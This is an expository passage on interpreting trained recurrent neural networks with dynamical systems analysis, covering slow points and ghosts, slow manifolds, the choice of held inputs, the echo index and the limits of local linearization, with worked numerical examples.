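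Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) confirmed this in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* by training many rank-one networks on the context task. The networks learned the task, and their selection vectors stayed the same while the direction of the effective input changed. The irrelevant input was still clearly visible in the averaged activity, which is further evidence that its presence there does not rule out input modulation.

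In a network of higher rank, the selection vector can change direction with context. If W = α₁β₁ᵀ + α₂β₂ᵀ, then s is a weighted sum of β₁ and β₂ whose weights depend on the slopes in D, and therefore on the context. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network by hand that used only selection-vector modulation. It had one rank for the decision and one for each of the two inputs.

Restricting a rectified network to rank one makes the complete search described earlier easy, but it also rules out one of the three mechanisms before training begins. Pagan and colleagues note that a rank-one network can closely match the activity of a full-rank network while performing the task by a different mechanism.

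## Slow points and the remnants of vanished fixed points

If a network has to store a number for 30 seconds, a state that drifts by a thousandth of the stored range in that time works as well as a fixed point, and a little noise would hide the difference. Training penalizes only errors made during trials, so it does not favor a fixed point over a slow enough one. The previous section treated a line attractor as a line of exact fixed points with an eigenvalue of zero. Trained networks only approximate this, so their analysis has to include the drift.

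### Linearizing where the state still moves

At a slow point p, the Taylor expansion keeps its constant term:

dδ/dt = A δ + F(p).

A linear system with an added constant is called affine. We can write such a system at any state p, but where F(p) is large, the trajectory leaves the neighbourhood of p before the linear part has much effect.

The constant shifts slow modes much more than modes that decay quickly. Let c be the component of F(p) along one mode, computed with that mode's left eigenvector, and let e be the component of the displacement along the same mode. Then de/dt = λe + c. If λ = −1 and c = 0.001, e settles at 0.001 instead of 0, which hardly matters. If λ = 0 with the same c, e grows from 0 to 0.03 after 30 time units and to 1 after 1,000. The analyst can therefore ignore the drift if c times the length of the task is small compared with the differences that affect the output.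 Sussillo and Barak found the constant negligible in practice but kept it in their calculations for correctness.

If A has no zero eigenvalue, the affine system has a fixed point at δ = −A⁻¹F(p). If this δ is small enough for the approximation to hold, the network probably has a true fixed point nearby, and the search stopped before reaching it. If A has a zero eigenvalue and F(p) has a component along that mode, the affine system has no fixed point, as happens at the nonzero minima of q.

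### Where q has a nonzero minimum

The gradient of q is AᵀF, and there are three ways for it to be zero. The velocity F can be zero, which gives a fixed point. The whole Jacobian can be zero, which is very unlikely in a large network. Or F can be a nonzero vector that satisfies

FᵀA = 0,

which makes the velocity itself a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue zero. Sussillo and Barak expect most nonzero minima in recurrent networks to be of this kind.

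Their example has two variables and a parameter a:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

At a fixed point, x₂ = x₁, so (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. If a is negative, there are two solutions. At a = −0.3, they are an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As a rises to zero, the two points approach each other and merge at (1/2, 1/2) in a saddle-node bifurcation. For positive a, there are no fixed points, but q still has a minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where the velocity is (−a/2, −a/2).

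The Jacobian there has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying it from the left by the velocity gives zero, as required. Its eigenvalues are 0, with eigenvector (1, 1), and −2, with eigenvector (1, −1). (The preprint of Sussillo and Barak's paper prints the second as −√2, but the eigenvalues must sum to −2, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.) Nearby states therefore converge quickly onto the diagonal and then drift slowly down it. The attractor has gone, but its remnant, called a ghost, still draws trajectories from a wide area into one narrow path.

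The Gauss–Newton method, which approximates the curvature of q by AᵀA, can perform poorly near a ghost. In the example, AᵀA has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so the approximation gives zero curvature along the slow direction. The true curvature there comes entirely from the second-derivative term that the method drops.

### How long a ghost delays the state

The linear approximation predicts a constant drift past the ghost, but not how the state eventually escapes. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the escape by keeping the next term of the expansion and reducing the dynamics near a ghost to one equation.

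Let γ be the speed at the ghost, v the direction of the velocity there, and κ = v · δ the displacement in that direction. Because vᵀA = 0, taking the dot product of the Taylor expansion with v removes the linear term. The other modes decay, so the displacement soon lies close to κṽ, where ṽ is the right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, scaled so that v · ṽ = 1. What remains is

dκ/dt = γ + βκ² + (higher terms),

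where β is half the second derivative of F along ṽ, measured in the direction v. Setting k = βκ and r = βγ gives the canonical form:

dk/dt = r + k².

Dinc and colleagues assume that β is not zero. If q curves upward in every direction at the minimum, β must be positive, because the curvature of q along ṽ is 2βγ, which equals 2r. An analyst can therefore estimate r from this curvature. In the two-variable example, r = a/4.

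Starting from k = 0, the solution is k = √r tan(√r t), which becomes infinite at t = π/(2√r), or about 16 time units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001. A trajectory that starts far away on the other side of the ghost takes twice as long, π/√r, or about 31 and 314 time units. In a real network the state stays finite, because the neglected terms dominate once it is far from the ghost. These terms have little effect on the delay, since the state spends 94 percent of the full passage within 10√r of the ghost.

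The drift estimate from the affine system holds for only part of this time, while the state lingers near the slow point, and fails as the state leaves. With r = 0.0001 and a start at k = 0, the affine system predicts that the state will reach 0.010 after 100 time units and 0.015 after 150, whereas the canonical form gives 0.016 and 0.14.

The delay at a saddle depends on how close the trajectory comes to the basin boundary, whereas every trajectory that passes all the way through a ghost takes about the same time, which is set by r. Doubling that time requires reducing r to a quarter of its value.

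A ghost can therefore act as a timer. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-one network of 100 units to keep its output off for 100 milliseconds and then switch it on. The trained network had a ghost, where the velocity came close to zero without reaching it. In the canonical form, waiting for a time T from k = 0 requires r = π²/(4T²), so long delays leave little room for error. (A later section covers what this does to learning.)

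### Which slow points are ghosts

Researchers define "ghost" differently. Sussillo and Barak called a point a ghost if the optimizer converged there with q above its tolerance. Dinc and colleagues use "slow point" only for strict local minima of q with q above zero, which is narrower than the usage in earlier sections, and call such a point a ghost if all the other modes decay. Zheng, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns*, also require the minimum to emerge from a merger of fixed points as some parameter changes. They warn that a nonzero minimum may be unrelated to any fixed point.

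These definitions are closely related in a recurrent network. Adding −F(p) to the constant input of each unit would turn the minimum p into a fixed point without changing the Jacobian. If all the other modes decay, p would then be a point where an attractor and a saddle merge. Every ghost in Dinc and colleagues' sense is therefore the remnant of a possible bifurcation, and the speed at the ghost shows how small a change of input would cause it. The network need not have gone through this bifurcation during training.

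The position of a ghost also depends on how the analyst measures speed, as Zheng and colleagues point out. In the two-variable example with a = 0.3, speed is lowest at x₂ = 0.65. Measuring x₂ in units half as large doubles its numerical velocity and moves the minimum to x₂ = 0.56. Fixed points do not move, because zero velocity is zero in any units. Two studies of the same network could therefore report its ghosts in slightly different places if one uses activations and the other uses firing rates.

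Finding a ghost also does not establish that it affects the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues studied a one-variable discrete system whose fixed points merge when a parameter reaches about 0.1116. At 0.1117, the system spent nearly every step close to the ghost. At 0.15, the ghost had no visible effect, although the minimum was still there. Comparing the passage time with the length of the task is a simple way to check whether a ghost matters.

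*Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) introduces a test for ghosts that uses trajectories. The program, PyGhostID, finds the slowest points along a trajectory, checks that the state later moves away, and looks for an eigenvalue that changes from negative to positive as the state passes. In the canonical form, this eigenvalue is 2k, which changes sign exactly at the ghost, whereas the eigenvalues close to a saddle keep their signs. The program found known ghosts in models from ecology and cell biology, and correctly ignored trajectories slowed by a nearby saddle or by inherently slow variables.

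The test is useful but not conclusive, because Koch and Nandan have not proved that every ghost produces the sign change, and they accept that something else might produce it too. They also expect noise to interfere with it. Some ghosts they found had more than one slow direction. In a model of two identical coupled neurons, one such ghost gathered trajectories and then spread them out. The canonical form has only one variable, so it does not cover these cases.

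### A sheet of slow points

Storing a continuous value takes a continuous set of states, rather than isolated points like ghosts. One example is the sheet of slow points in a network that Sussillo and Barak trained to average its last two input pulses. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random height between −1 and 1, and a second input signalled when a pulse was present. After each pulse, the network has to shift the latest value into the place of the previous one and store the new value as the latest. An engineer might build this memory as a plane attractor, with one dimension for each value.

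The trained network's sheet approximates this. At every slow point on it, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 modes decayed quickly. The search also found two points on the sheet that Sussillo and Barak treat as true fixed points. One attracts in both directions along the sheet, and the second attracts in one direction and repels in the other.

In the 1,000-second simulations, these two points organized the slow flow across the sheet. Over the 30 seconds the task could require, the sheet worked as a memory for any pair of values. A list of fixed points alone would have been very misleading about this network, because a single attractor can hold only one pair of values.

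To find out whether the sheet depended on finely tuned weights, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights. The noise had standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and they tested 50 perturbed networks at each level, with 1,000 test examples for each network. At 0.006, the level they examined in more detail, the mean squared error was below 0.01, compared with around 10⁻⁷ for the unperturbed network, so the typical error was still less than 0.1. The main fault was that the output drifted. In the perturbed network they show, the sheet was in about the same place, but q had risen at all of its points and there was a fixed point away from the sheet.

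A rough calculation suggests why the damage was limited. If the eigenvectors are close to orthogonal, noise of this size should shift a zero eigenvalue by at most about 0.006. A mode with an eigenvalue of −0.006 has a time constant of about 170 seconds, so it loses 16 percent of its size in 30 seconds, which is noticeable but does not ruin the memory. The shift would be larger if the dynamics were strongly non-normal, as the previous section explained.

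### Why the sheet survives when its fixed points do not

Suppose a continuous set of fixed points attracts nearby states from the sides, and a small change in the weights adds a velocity of size ε. The attraction opposes this velocity in the sideways directions, so if the sideways eigenvalue is −2, the state settles about ε/2 away from its old position. Along the set, the eigenvalue is zero and nothing opposes the added velocity, so the state drifts at a speed of about ε. The individual fixed points disappear, except where the added velocity along the set is zero, but the set as a whole moves only slightly.

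Neil Fenichel's theorem makes this precise, and *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) applies it to memory networks. The original set of fixed points must be connected and bounded, and must include any edges it has. It must also be normally hyperbolic, which for an attracting set means that the real parts of the sideways eigenvalues stay clearly below zero everywhere on the set. If the dynamics are smooth and the change is small enough, the changed system has a slow manifold nearby, an attracting set of the same shape. Trajectories on this manifold can leave it only at an edge.

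One of Ságodi and colleagues' examples has two rectified units that inhibit each other with strength w:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(1 − w x₂, 0)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(1 − w x₁, 0).

With w = 1, every state on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues are 0 along the line and −2 across it. Changing w by one percent gives:

| w | Eigenvalue along the line | Fixed points | Distance from the middle after 10 time units |
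|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | one attractor in the middle | 10 percent smaller |
| 1 | 0 | the whole line | unchanged |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | a saddle in the middle and an attractor at each end | 11 percent larger, until the state reaches an end |

(Rectified units are not smooth, so the theorem needs an extra condition, and Ságodi and colleagues report that this system meets it.) The three systems have one, infinitely many and three fixed points, respectively, yet they would perform almost equally well in a task that lasts 10 time units. After 1,000 time units, the first would have lost the stored value completely, and the third would retain only which half of the line the value was in.

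This also explains why trained networks have lines and sheets of slow points rather than exact continuous attractors. An exact continuous attractor needs an eigenvalue of zero at every point, and almost any change in the weights destroys it. Gradient descent with noisy updates has essentially no chance of finding weights that produce one, but it only has to come close. Since the slow manifold survives small changes in the weights, many nearby sets of weights work.

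Conversely, Ságodi and colleagues prove that if the highest speed on an attracting, normally hyperbolic slow manifold is η, then a change to the dynamics no larger than η can turn the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. The highest speed therefore measures how close a network is to an exact continuous attractor. It also limits forgetting, because the average error after a time t is at most ηt. For long times, this limit exceeds the size of the manifold and is no longer useful.

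### What the number of fixed points means

On a slow manifold, the number of fixed points can depend on very small differences in the weights. Ságodi and colleagues perturbed a six-neuron model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading, in which the fixed points originally form a closed ring. Random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, but the ring persisted.

They then trained ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units either to track a heading from its angular velocity or to remember a target's position on a circle. All the solutions they describe had a ring-shaped slow manifold. Most had attractors and saddles alternating around the ring, in numbers that varied widely between networks, while a few had limit cycles. In the networks whose spectra they show, the largest eigenvalue stayed near zero around the ring, with a clear gap to the next.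 They added noise to the states during training, which favours networks that pull nearby states strongly toward the ring, so networks trained without noise may not show the same gap.

Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps of a training trial but differ greatly afterwards. Each state eventually settled at an attractor, leaving an error in the remembered angle that was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. This is expected, because if n attractors are evenly spaced around a ring and each state moves to the nearest, the average error is 90/n degrees, or 22.5 degrees for four attractors and about 6 for 16.

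A network's behavior during a trial may not show whether it will later settle at a fixed point or follow a cycle. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained rank-two networks to withhold a response during a delay and then give it. Some networks used slow points and others used a limit cycle, with equivalent results within the trial. After the trial, the networks with slow points settled into constant activity, while those with a limit cycle repeated the whole sequence. Limit cycles became more common when the task also required the output to be off for 30 milliseconds after the response. A seemingly minor choice in experimental design can therefore change a network's long-term dynamics.

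Counting fixed points is still useful for networks with discrete memories. If all the eigenvalues at a fixed point are well away from the stability boundary, a small change in the weights moves the point slightly but cannot remove it, so the count of eight attractors in the three-bit memory network is meaningful. For continuous memories, it is more informative to compare the shape of the slow manifold, the highest speed on it and the gap between its slow and fast eigenvalues. These comparisons work for networks with different numbers of fixed points, unlike the transition graphs described earlier.

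Researchers have begun to report such measures together. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) examines fixed points, eigenvalue spectra and speed along the manifold in networks trained on the same two kinds of task. It focuses on divisive normalization, in which the combined activity of other units scales down each unit's response. Networks with this feature formed stable slow manifolds, while continuous-time networks without it failed to stay normally hyperbolic. The gap between slow and fast modes is therefore worth measuring in each network, because without a gap the manifold is not guaranteed to persist after a small change in the weights.

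## Choosing which inputs to hold constant

As the previous section explained, adding a small constant to the units' input can turn a ghost into a fixed point. It can also destroy a fixed point. An input held constant can have either effect, so a list of fixed points means little without the input used to find them.

### A memory that a steady input removes

A single unit that excites itself shows how much the input can matter:

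dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u.

At a fixed point, u = x − 2 tanh(x). As x increases, the right-hand side rises to 0.533 at x = −0.881, falls to −0.533 at x = 0.881, then rises again. These turning points are where its slope is zero, which requires tanh²(x) = 1/2. The unit therefore has three fixed points when u is between −0.533 and 0.533, and one when u is outside this range.

| Held input u | Attractors | Unstable point |
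|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.92 and 1.92 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.52 and 2.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.533 | 2.51 | merges with the lower attractor at −0.88 |
| 1 | 2.99 | none |

An analyst who searched for fixed points only at u = 0 would describe a one-bit memory with its boundary at zero. But under a steady input of 1, the unit stores nothing, because every starting state ends at 2.99. A weaker input also makes the description wrong for some states. A state of −0.2 falls to the lower attractor at u = 0, but at u = 0.3 it lies above the boundary and rises to the upper one.

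We need both analyses to explain how a pulse flips the memory. The pulse must carry the state from −1.92 past zero, which is the boundary once the pulse ends. A pulse of 0.5 never does this, however long it lasts, because the lower attractor still exists at that input. A pulse of 0.6 removes the attractor but leaves a ghost, and the state takes about 12 time units to pass it and reach zero. A pulse of 0.6 that lasts 10 time units therefore has no lasting effect.

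### What each choice shows

Holding the input at zero shows where the state goes when the input stops, which is what matters in the three-bit memory network. Zero is a less natural choice for the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which read a word at every step. For those networks, the zero-input fixed points are reference points for calculating how each word changes the state, and the calculation is only as accurate as the linear approximation is for changes of that size. In some other tasks, the network never receives an all-zero input, so its zero-input fixed points may be irrelevant to the computation.

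If a constant cue determines what the network does, the analyst should hold the cue at its actual value. Sussillo and Barak did this for their sine-wave generator because the cue is present throughout each oscillation and sets the oscillation's frequency. With the cue at zero, they would have analysed a system that never produces any of the 51 waves.

Holding a fluctuating input at its average shows what the network does if the fluctuations are too small or too fast to move the state far. Suppose the input to the one-unit network alternates between +1 and −1, so its average is zero. If it switches every 0.1 time units, the state wobbles by about 0.05 around 1.92 or −1.92, and the analysis at u = 0 is accurate. If it switches every 10 time units, the state has time to change sign after every switch (reaching zero takes about 4 time units), so the network does not have the two memories found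 at u = 0. The average may also be a value the input never takes, as in this example.

A network that reads text has one map per token, so the intent-detection networks of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, have about 1,000 maps. A fixed point with one token held constant is where the state would settle if that token repeated forever. Such points are worth studying in a network that counts a's, because its task includes long runs of a's. Voice-assistant requests don't contain long runs of one word, so the fixed points for a single word mainly show the direction in which that word pushes the state. To find out what a phrase does, the analyst has to apply the maps of its words in order.

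### Following fixed points between task periods

Many laboratory tasks consist of periods in which the input is constant apart from noise. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, treated each period as a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. They trained networks on up to 15 tasks that involve directions on a circle. Four inputs carry the stimuli, and a rule input identifies the task. In most of the tasks, a fixation input is 1 until the network has to respond. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the same tasks in its simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, and it also cites their piecewise-constant inputs as the property that makes fixed-point analysis possible.

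In one of these tasks, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, keeps it in memory through a delay and then responds in that direction. The inputs before the stimulus and during the delay are identical, so both periods have the same fixed points, with one in the centre and an approximate ring attractor around it. Before the stimulus, the state settles at the centre. The stimulus moves it outwards, and during the delay it settles on the ring at a position that stores the direction. Which fixed points matter therefore depends on where the state starts as well as on the held input.

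When the fixation input drops to zero, the network has a different ring, oriented so that the position on it drives the output. To find out how the two rings are related, Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points at intermediate inputs,

(1 − α) u_memory + α u_response,

with α increasing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A ring was present at every step and turned smoothly from one orientation to the other, so they count it as one ring that both periods use. The real input jumps from one value to the other, and the network never saw the intermediate inputs during training. The interpolation is a way of matching up fixed points, and it does not describe what happens during a trial.

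A dynamical motif is a set of fixed points, together with the dynamics around it, that recurs across periods or tasks. In a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, where MemoryAnti requires a response in the opposite direction, the state moves to a different attractor for each task while the stimulus is present. The network then uses the same ring of fixed points for both tasks during the delay and the response. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, which is evidence against the idea that networks reuse motifs only because they have too few units.

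A network trained on 15 tasks can have hundreds of fixed points, so Driscoll and colleagues followed only the one closest to the state at the end of the period. For two tasks that sort directions into categories, they followed the closest unstable point instead, because it seemed more relevant to the decision. This point moved smoothly during the interpolation between the tasks, and its largest eigenvalue changed little. They interpreted it as a shared boundary that pushes the state towards one category or the other. For two tasks with less in common, one requiring a delayed response away from the stimulus and the other an immediate response towards it, the closest fixed point jumped to a distant location partway through the interpolation, and the stability of the dynamics around it changed. They classified the two tasks' motifs as distinct.

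They accepted points with q as high as 10⁻³, which leaves room for doubt. At that value the state moves by about 0.045 per step and would travel 0.45 in ten steps at constant velocity. They chose this wide range to bring out the relevant dynamics in each case, so the evidence that a particular motif is shared depends partly on how slow its points are.

### Why the path between two inputs matters

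A jump along a straight path between two inputs does not prove that two fixed points are unrelated, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-unit network, for example, the only fixed point is at −2.99 when u = −1 and at 2.99 when u = 1. When u is raised directly from −1 to 1, the lower point vanishes at u = 0.533, so the two points look unrelated.

Now suppose that a second input can weaken the unit's self-excitation w, which is 2 in the equation above. In a larger network, an input can do this by pushing units onto the flat parts of their S-curves. The bistable range extends to

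u = ±[√(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)],

which gives 0.533 at w = 2 and shrinks to zero at w = 1. The analyst can therefore lower w to 0.5 while u is still −1, raise u to 1, and then restore w to 2. Along this path the network always has exactly one fixed point, which moves continuously from −2.99 to 2.99.

The formula gives a curve in input space that separates the region with three fixed points from the region with one. Straight interpolation samples only one line through the input space. A smooth path between two fixed points is good evidence that they are related, but a bifurcation on one path doesn't show that they are unrelated, because another path may avoid it. With 20 input dimensions, no one can check every path.

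### Lesions and a new rule input

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether motifs explain which tasks fail when part of the network is damaged. They grouped units by the task periods in which their activity varied most across stimuli, then set the output of one group to zero for the whole trial. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points barely moved during the stimulus, but the ring of fixed points no longer turned towards the output in the response period. Silencing a group associated with responding away from the stimulus hardly changed the fixed points in MemoryPro, which does not require such responses.

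These results link groups of units to particular motifs only loosely. The cutoff that separates the groups is arbitrary, and in two cases, two neighbouring groups were removed together. The groups also align with individual units only if activity cannot be negative. In networks with tanh units, similar groupings appeared in the correlations between task periods but did not correspond to separate sets of units.

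In a further experiment, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, then fixed all the weights and trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti, a constant vector added to the units' inputs. Networks that had learned two tasks containing the necessary motifs learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Learning was much slower and more variable in networks that lacked a motif for responding in the opposite direction, although some eventually formed a new motif through the rule input alone. A constant input can therefore select dynamics that the recurrent weights already support, and can sometimes create new ones.

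### When the input changes slowly

If the input keeps changing, the network generally has no fixed point, because a state that is still at one input starts to move at the next. When the change is slow enough, the state follows a moving fixed point. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2016), in *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, studied this in systems with fast variables x and slow variables b:

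dx/dt = f(x, b)
db/dt = ε g(x, b),

where ε is small. Holding b constant gives fixed points of the fast variables, which they call adiabatic fixed points. Most of these are irrelevant to any given trajectory. The target point is the one that the state would reach if b stopped changing at that moment, and an analyst can find it by freezing b and running the simulation until it settles. Minimizing the speed of x alone finds the unstable adiabatic fixed points too. Minimizing the speed of x and b together generally misses both kinds, because b is still moving there.

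In the three-neuron network, the slow variables are the neurons' thresholds, which adapt to recent activity. A slow external input can also serve as a slow variable, but the network cannot influence it.

The state's distance from the target point shows whether the description is useful. If the target moves at speed v and displacements from it decay at rate |λ|, the state trails it by about v/|λ|. In the one-unit network, with u rising through zero at 0.01 per time unit, the upper attractor moves at 0.012 and has λ = −0.83, so the lag is only about 0.014. Wernecke and colleagues call this the adiabatic regime, in which making the slow variables slower brings the trajectory closer to its targets. In the non-adiabatic regime, the average distance hardly depends on ε, and the target points give little information about the motion.

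Even a very slow input can cause sudden jumps. As u rises towards 0.533, λ at the lower attractor approaches zero and the lag grows, until the attractor vanishes. The target point then switches to the upper attractor, at 2.51, and the state follows. If u sweeps slowly back and forth between −1 and 1, the state is near −1.92 each time u rises through zero and near 1.92 each time it falls through zero. Plotted over time, the distance to the target would stay small for long stretches, interrupted by brief jumps.

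### When the input changes quickly

When the input changes quickly, the state has no time to settle near a fixed point. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) replaces the attracting fixed point with an attracting trajectory, which for a given input sequence is a sequence of states that obeys the update at every step and draws in all nearby states at a rate that does not fade with time. The echo index is the number of such trajectories, provided that they stay apart and together attract almost every starting state. An index of 1 means the network's state eventually stops depending on where it started, and an index of 2 means the network can store one bit while its activity keeps changing.

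Small input fluctuations provably preserve the attractors found at a held input. Suppose the update at the held input shrinks every displacement from a fixed point to at most a fraction M of its length, and the fluctuations change the result of an update by at most γ. A displacement of length d then becomes at most Md + γ after one step, so the state ends up within γ/(1 − M) of the old fixed point. With M = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, this distance is 0.1. If the contraction still holds that far out, the held-input analysis remains a good approximation. Because M bounds the fraction of a displacement's length that remains after one step, it can be much larger in a non-normal network than the eigenvalues suggest.

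Strong inputs have the opposite effect. If every unit receives a large enough input, they all operate on the flat parts of their S-curves, and differences between states disappear. Ceni and colleagues proved that the echo index is then 1 for any recurrent weights. A network with many memories at zero input can therefore lose all of them while a strong input is present.

They demonstrated the change with a single unit whose next state is tanh(1.01x + wu), where u is a random number between −1 and 1 at each step and w is now the strength of the input. Without input, the unit has attractors near −0.17 and 0.17. With 1.01 as the self-excitation, the formula for the bistable range gives an input limit of about 0.0007. At w = 0.0006, the ten starting states they tried converged to two separate responses. At w = 0.01, they converged to a single response that switched between the ghosts of the two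 attractors. At w = 0.05, the response wandered around zero without switching. In this unit, an input less than a hundredth of the size of the stored values is enough to make a zero-input analysis fail.

The same approach works on trained networks, because the analyst can run many starting states through one input sequence and count the distinct responses that remain. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-unit network to output one of two continuously varying signals, depending on which of two control pulses came last. With the control pulses off, 100 random starting states converged to two irregular trajectories, one for each context. Neither trajectory comes to rest, but together they store the context as two fixed points would. To explain how a pulse switches the context, the analyst also needs to find the boundary between the basins, which also moves with the input.

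*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) introduced an algorithm that instead extracts stable states and the connections between them from the trajectory recorded while a network performs its task. The paper's evidence for the algorithm is limited to tasks with a finite number of stable states.

### Freezing a memory as if it were an input

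Some networks carry information between steps in several forms, and an analyst can simplify such a network by holding one form constant, as if it were an input. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, did this with the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks, on each input. The version Hannagan studied classifies photographs in 50 ticks with 4,096 neurons. At each tick, it attends to parts of the image, combines them with the neurons' current activity z, and computes new activity from each neuron's recent input history. It also updates a synchronization memory, a running average of the products of pairs of neurons' activities. The network uses this memory to compute both its answer and where to attend next.

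Hannagan froze the image features, the synchronization memory and the input history at one tick, which leaves an ordinary map from z to z. Repeating this map converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, taken from 256 images at various ticks. The largest eigenvalue magnitude was below 1 at every fixed point, with a median of 0.15. A further 3,456 runs from random states and from other images' states all reached the same fixed points as before, so each frozen map appears to have a single attractor. (These runs would have missed any saddles.)

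The fixed point moves at every tick because the memory changes. The state was on average 41.4 from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one. Hannagan regards this one-tick lag as largely structural. Each tick shrinks the state's distance to the fixed point of that tick's frozen map to a median of 11 percent of its earlier value, but then the memory changes and the fixed point moves. Any network that contracts this strongly towards a moving target would show the same lag. Training does not create the contraction, since an untrained network has it too. How far the fixed point moves at each tick is more informative about this network. About 77 percent of its squared motion was common to all images.

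Freezing the image features is harmless, because the network computes them once and never changes them. The synchronization memory and the input history are different, because both depend on z. By the definition used since the first section, they belong to the state. Freezing them cuts the loop through which a change in z alters the memory and the memory then alters z. Two variables are enough to show what this can hide:

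z → 0.1z + m
m → 0.2z + 0.9m.

When m is held constant, a displacement of z shrinks to a tenth of its size at every step. When both variables can change, the eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, so a typical disturbance eventually grows by 10 percent per step. Hannagan's eigenvalues likewise describe only how z responds while the memory stays constant. The memory in this network hardly decays over 50 ticks, so a disturbance that enters it can persist long after z has recovered.

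The answer also depends on the memory. Hannagan held z constant after tick 4 while the memory continued to accumulate it, and accuracy at the last tick fell from 73 to 28 percent. Holding z constant after tick 10 or 20 reduced accuracy to 2 or 3 percent. The network's answer therefore depends on the range of states it has passed through, and no single fixed point of a frozen map contains that answer. The Jacobian of z, the memory and the input history together would show whether the complete system is as stable as its frozen parts.

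## When local linear analysis gives the wrong global picture

Explanations of trained networks usually go beyond the motion near each fixed point. For example, an explanation might be that a network has exactly two memories and that every trajectory ends at one of them. A list of fixed points and eigenvalues may not support such an explanation.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

A fixed point of a differential equation is hyperbolic if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at that point has a nonzero real part. (In discrete time, no eigenvalue may have a magnitude of 1.) According to the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories near a hyperbolic fixed point into those of the linearized system. So if the linearized system has a saddle with one repelling direction, the network does too.

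The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. The change of coordinates can bend and stretch the state space enough to turn a spiral into a straight approach, so the theorem covers the type of the fixed point but not its frequencies or time constants. It also gives no size for the region where it holds. In the system

dx/dt = −0.001x + x³,

the origin is an attractor with an eigenvalue of −0.001, but the velocity changes sign at x = ±0.032, and every state farther out than that moves away. An eigenvalue a hundred times smaller would make the basin ten times narrower.

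If an eigenvalue is zero, the theorem does not apply. The systems dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = +x³ have the same linearization at the origin, dx/dt = 0, which predicts that a state starting at 0.1 stays there forever. In the first system, the state shrinks as 0.1/√(1 + 0.02t) and reaches 0.071 after 50 time units. In the second, it diverges to infinity in the same time. The origin attracts nearby states in the first system and repels them in the second because of the sign of the cubic term, which the linearization omits.

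An ideal integrator is in this situation because it has a zero eigenvalue at every point on its line. Linear analysis can show that the state returns to the line after being pushed off it, but can't establish whether it stays in place along the line. A trained network usually has an eigenvalue near zero instead, so the theorem applies, but perhaps only in a region as small as the one in the first example. It is safer to start simulations at several positions along the line and measure the drift over the duration of the task.

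### An oscillation that a fixed-point search misses

Even a hyperbolic attractor with comfortably negative eigenvalues can give a misleading picture. Consider a two-variable system written in terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ:

dr/dt = −r(r² − 1/4)(r² − 1)
dθ/dt = 1.

The system's only fixed point is the origin, where the eigenvalues are −1/4 ± i, so nearby states spiral inwards with a time constant of 4. An analyst who looked only at this linearization would conclude that the system always comes to rest.

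The derivative dr/dt is negative for r below 1/2, positive between 1/2 and 1, and negative above 1. States that start inside r = 1/2 therefore decay to the origin, while those that start outside it approach the circle r = 1 and keep rotating. That circle is an attracting limit cycle, and the one at r = 1/2 is a repelling cycle that separates the two basins.

Better sampling would not help the search described earlier, because the speed in this system increases steadily with r, so descent on q leads back to the origin even from a state on the oscillation. The counting rule for fixed points doesn't reveal the cycle either, because a single attractor satisfies it. The fixed point is stable, and nothing about it suggests that a cycle exists. In the sine-wave network, by contrast, the fixed point inside each oscillation was unstable, which showed that the state had to go somewhere else.

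### Basin boundaries

The stable manifold of a saddle is the set of states whose trajectories converge to it. The unstable manifold is the set of states whose trajectories converge to it when time runs backwards, and it forms the routes by which trajectories leave. Near the saddle, both manifolds follow its eigenvectors, but they can curve at greater distances.

In the two-variable system from the first section, the boundary between the two basins is the stable manifold of the saddle at the origin, where it is tangent to (1, −1.37). A straight line in that direction passes through x₂ = −1.23 at x₁ = 0.9, but integrating the equations puts the boundary at about −1.93. A state at (0.9, −1.5) lies between the line and the true boundary. It would end at the attractor (−1, −1/2) if the line were the boundary, but it actually ends at the one at (1, 1/2).

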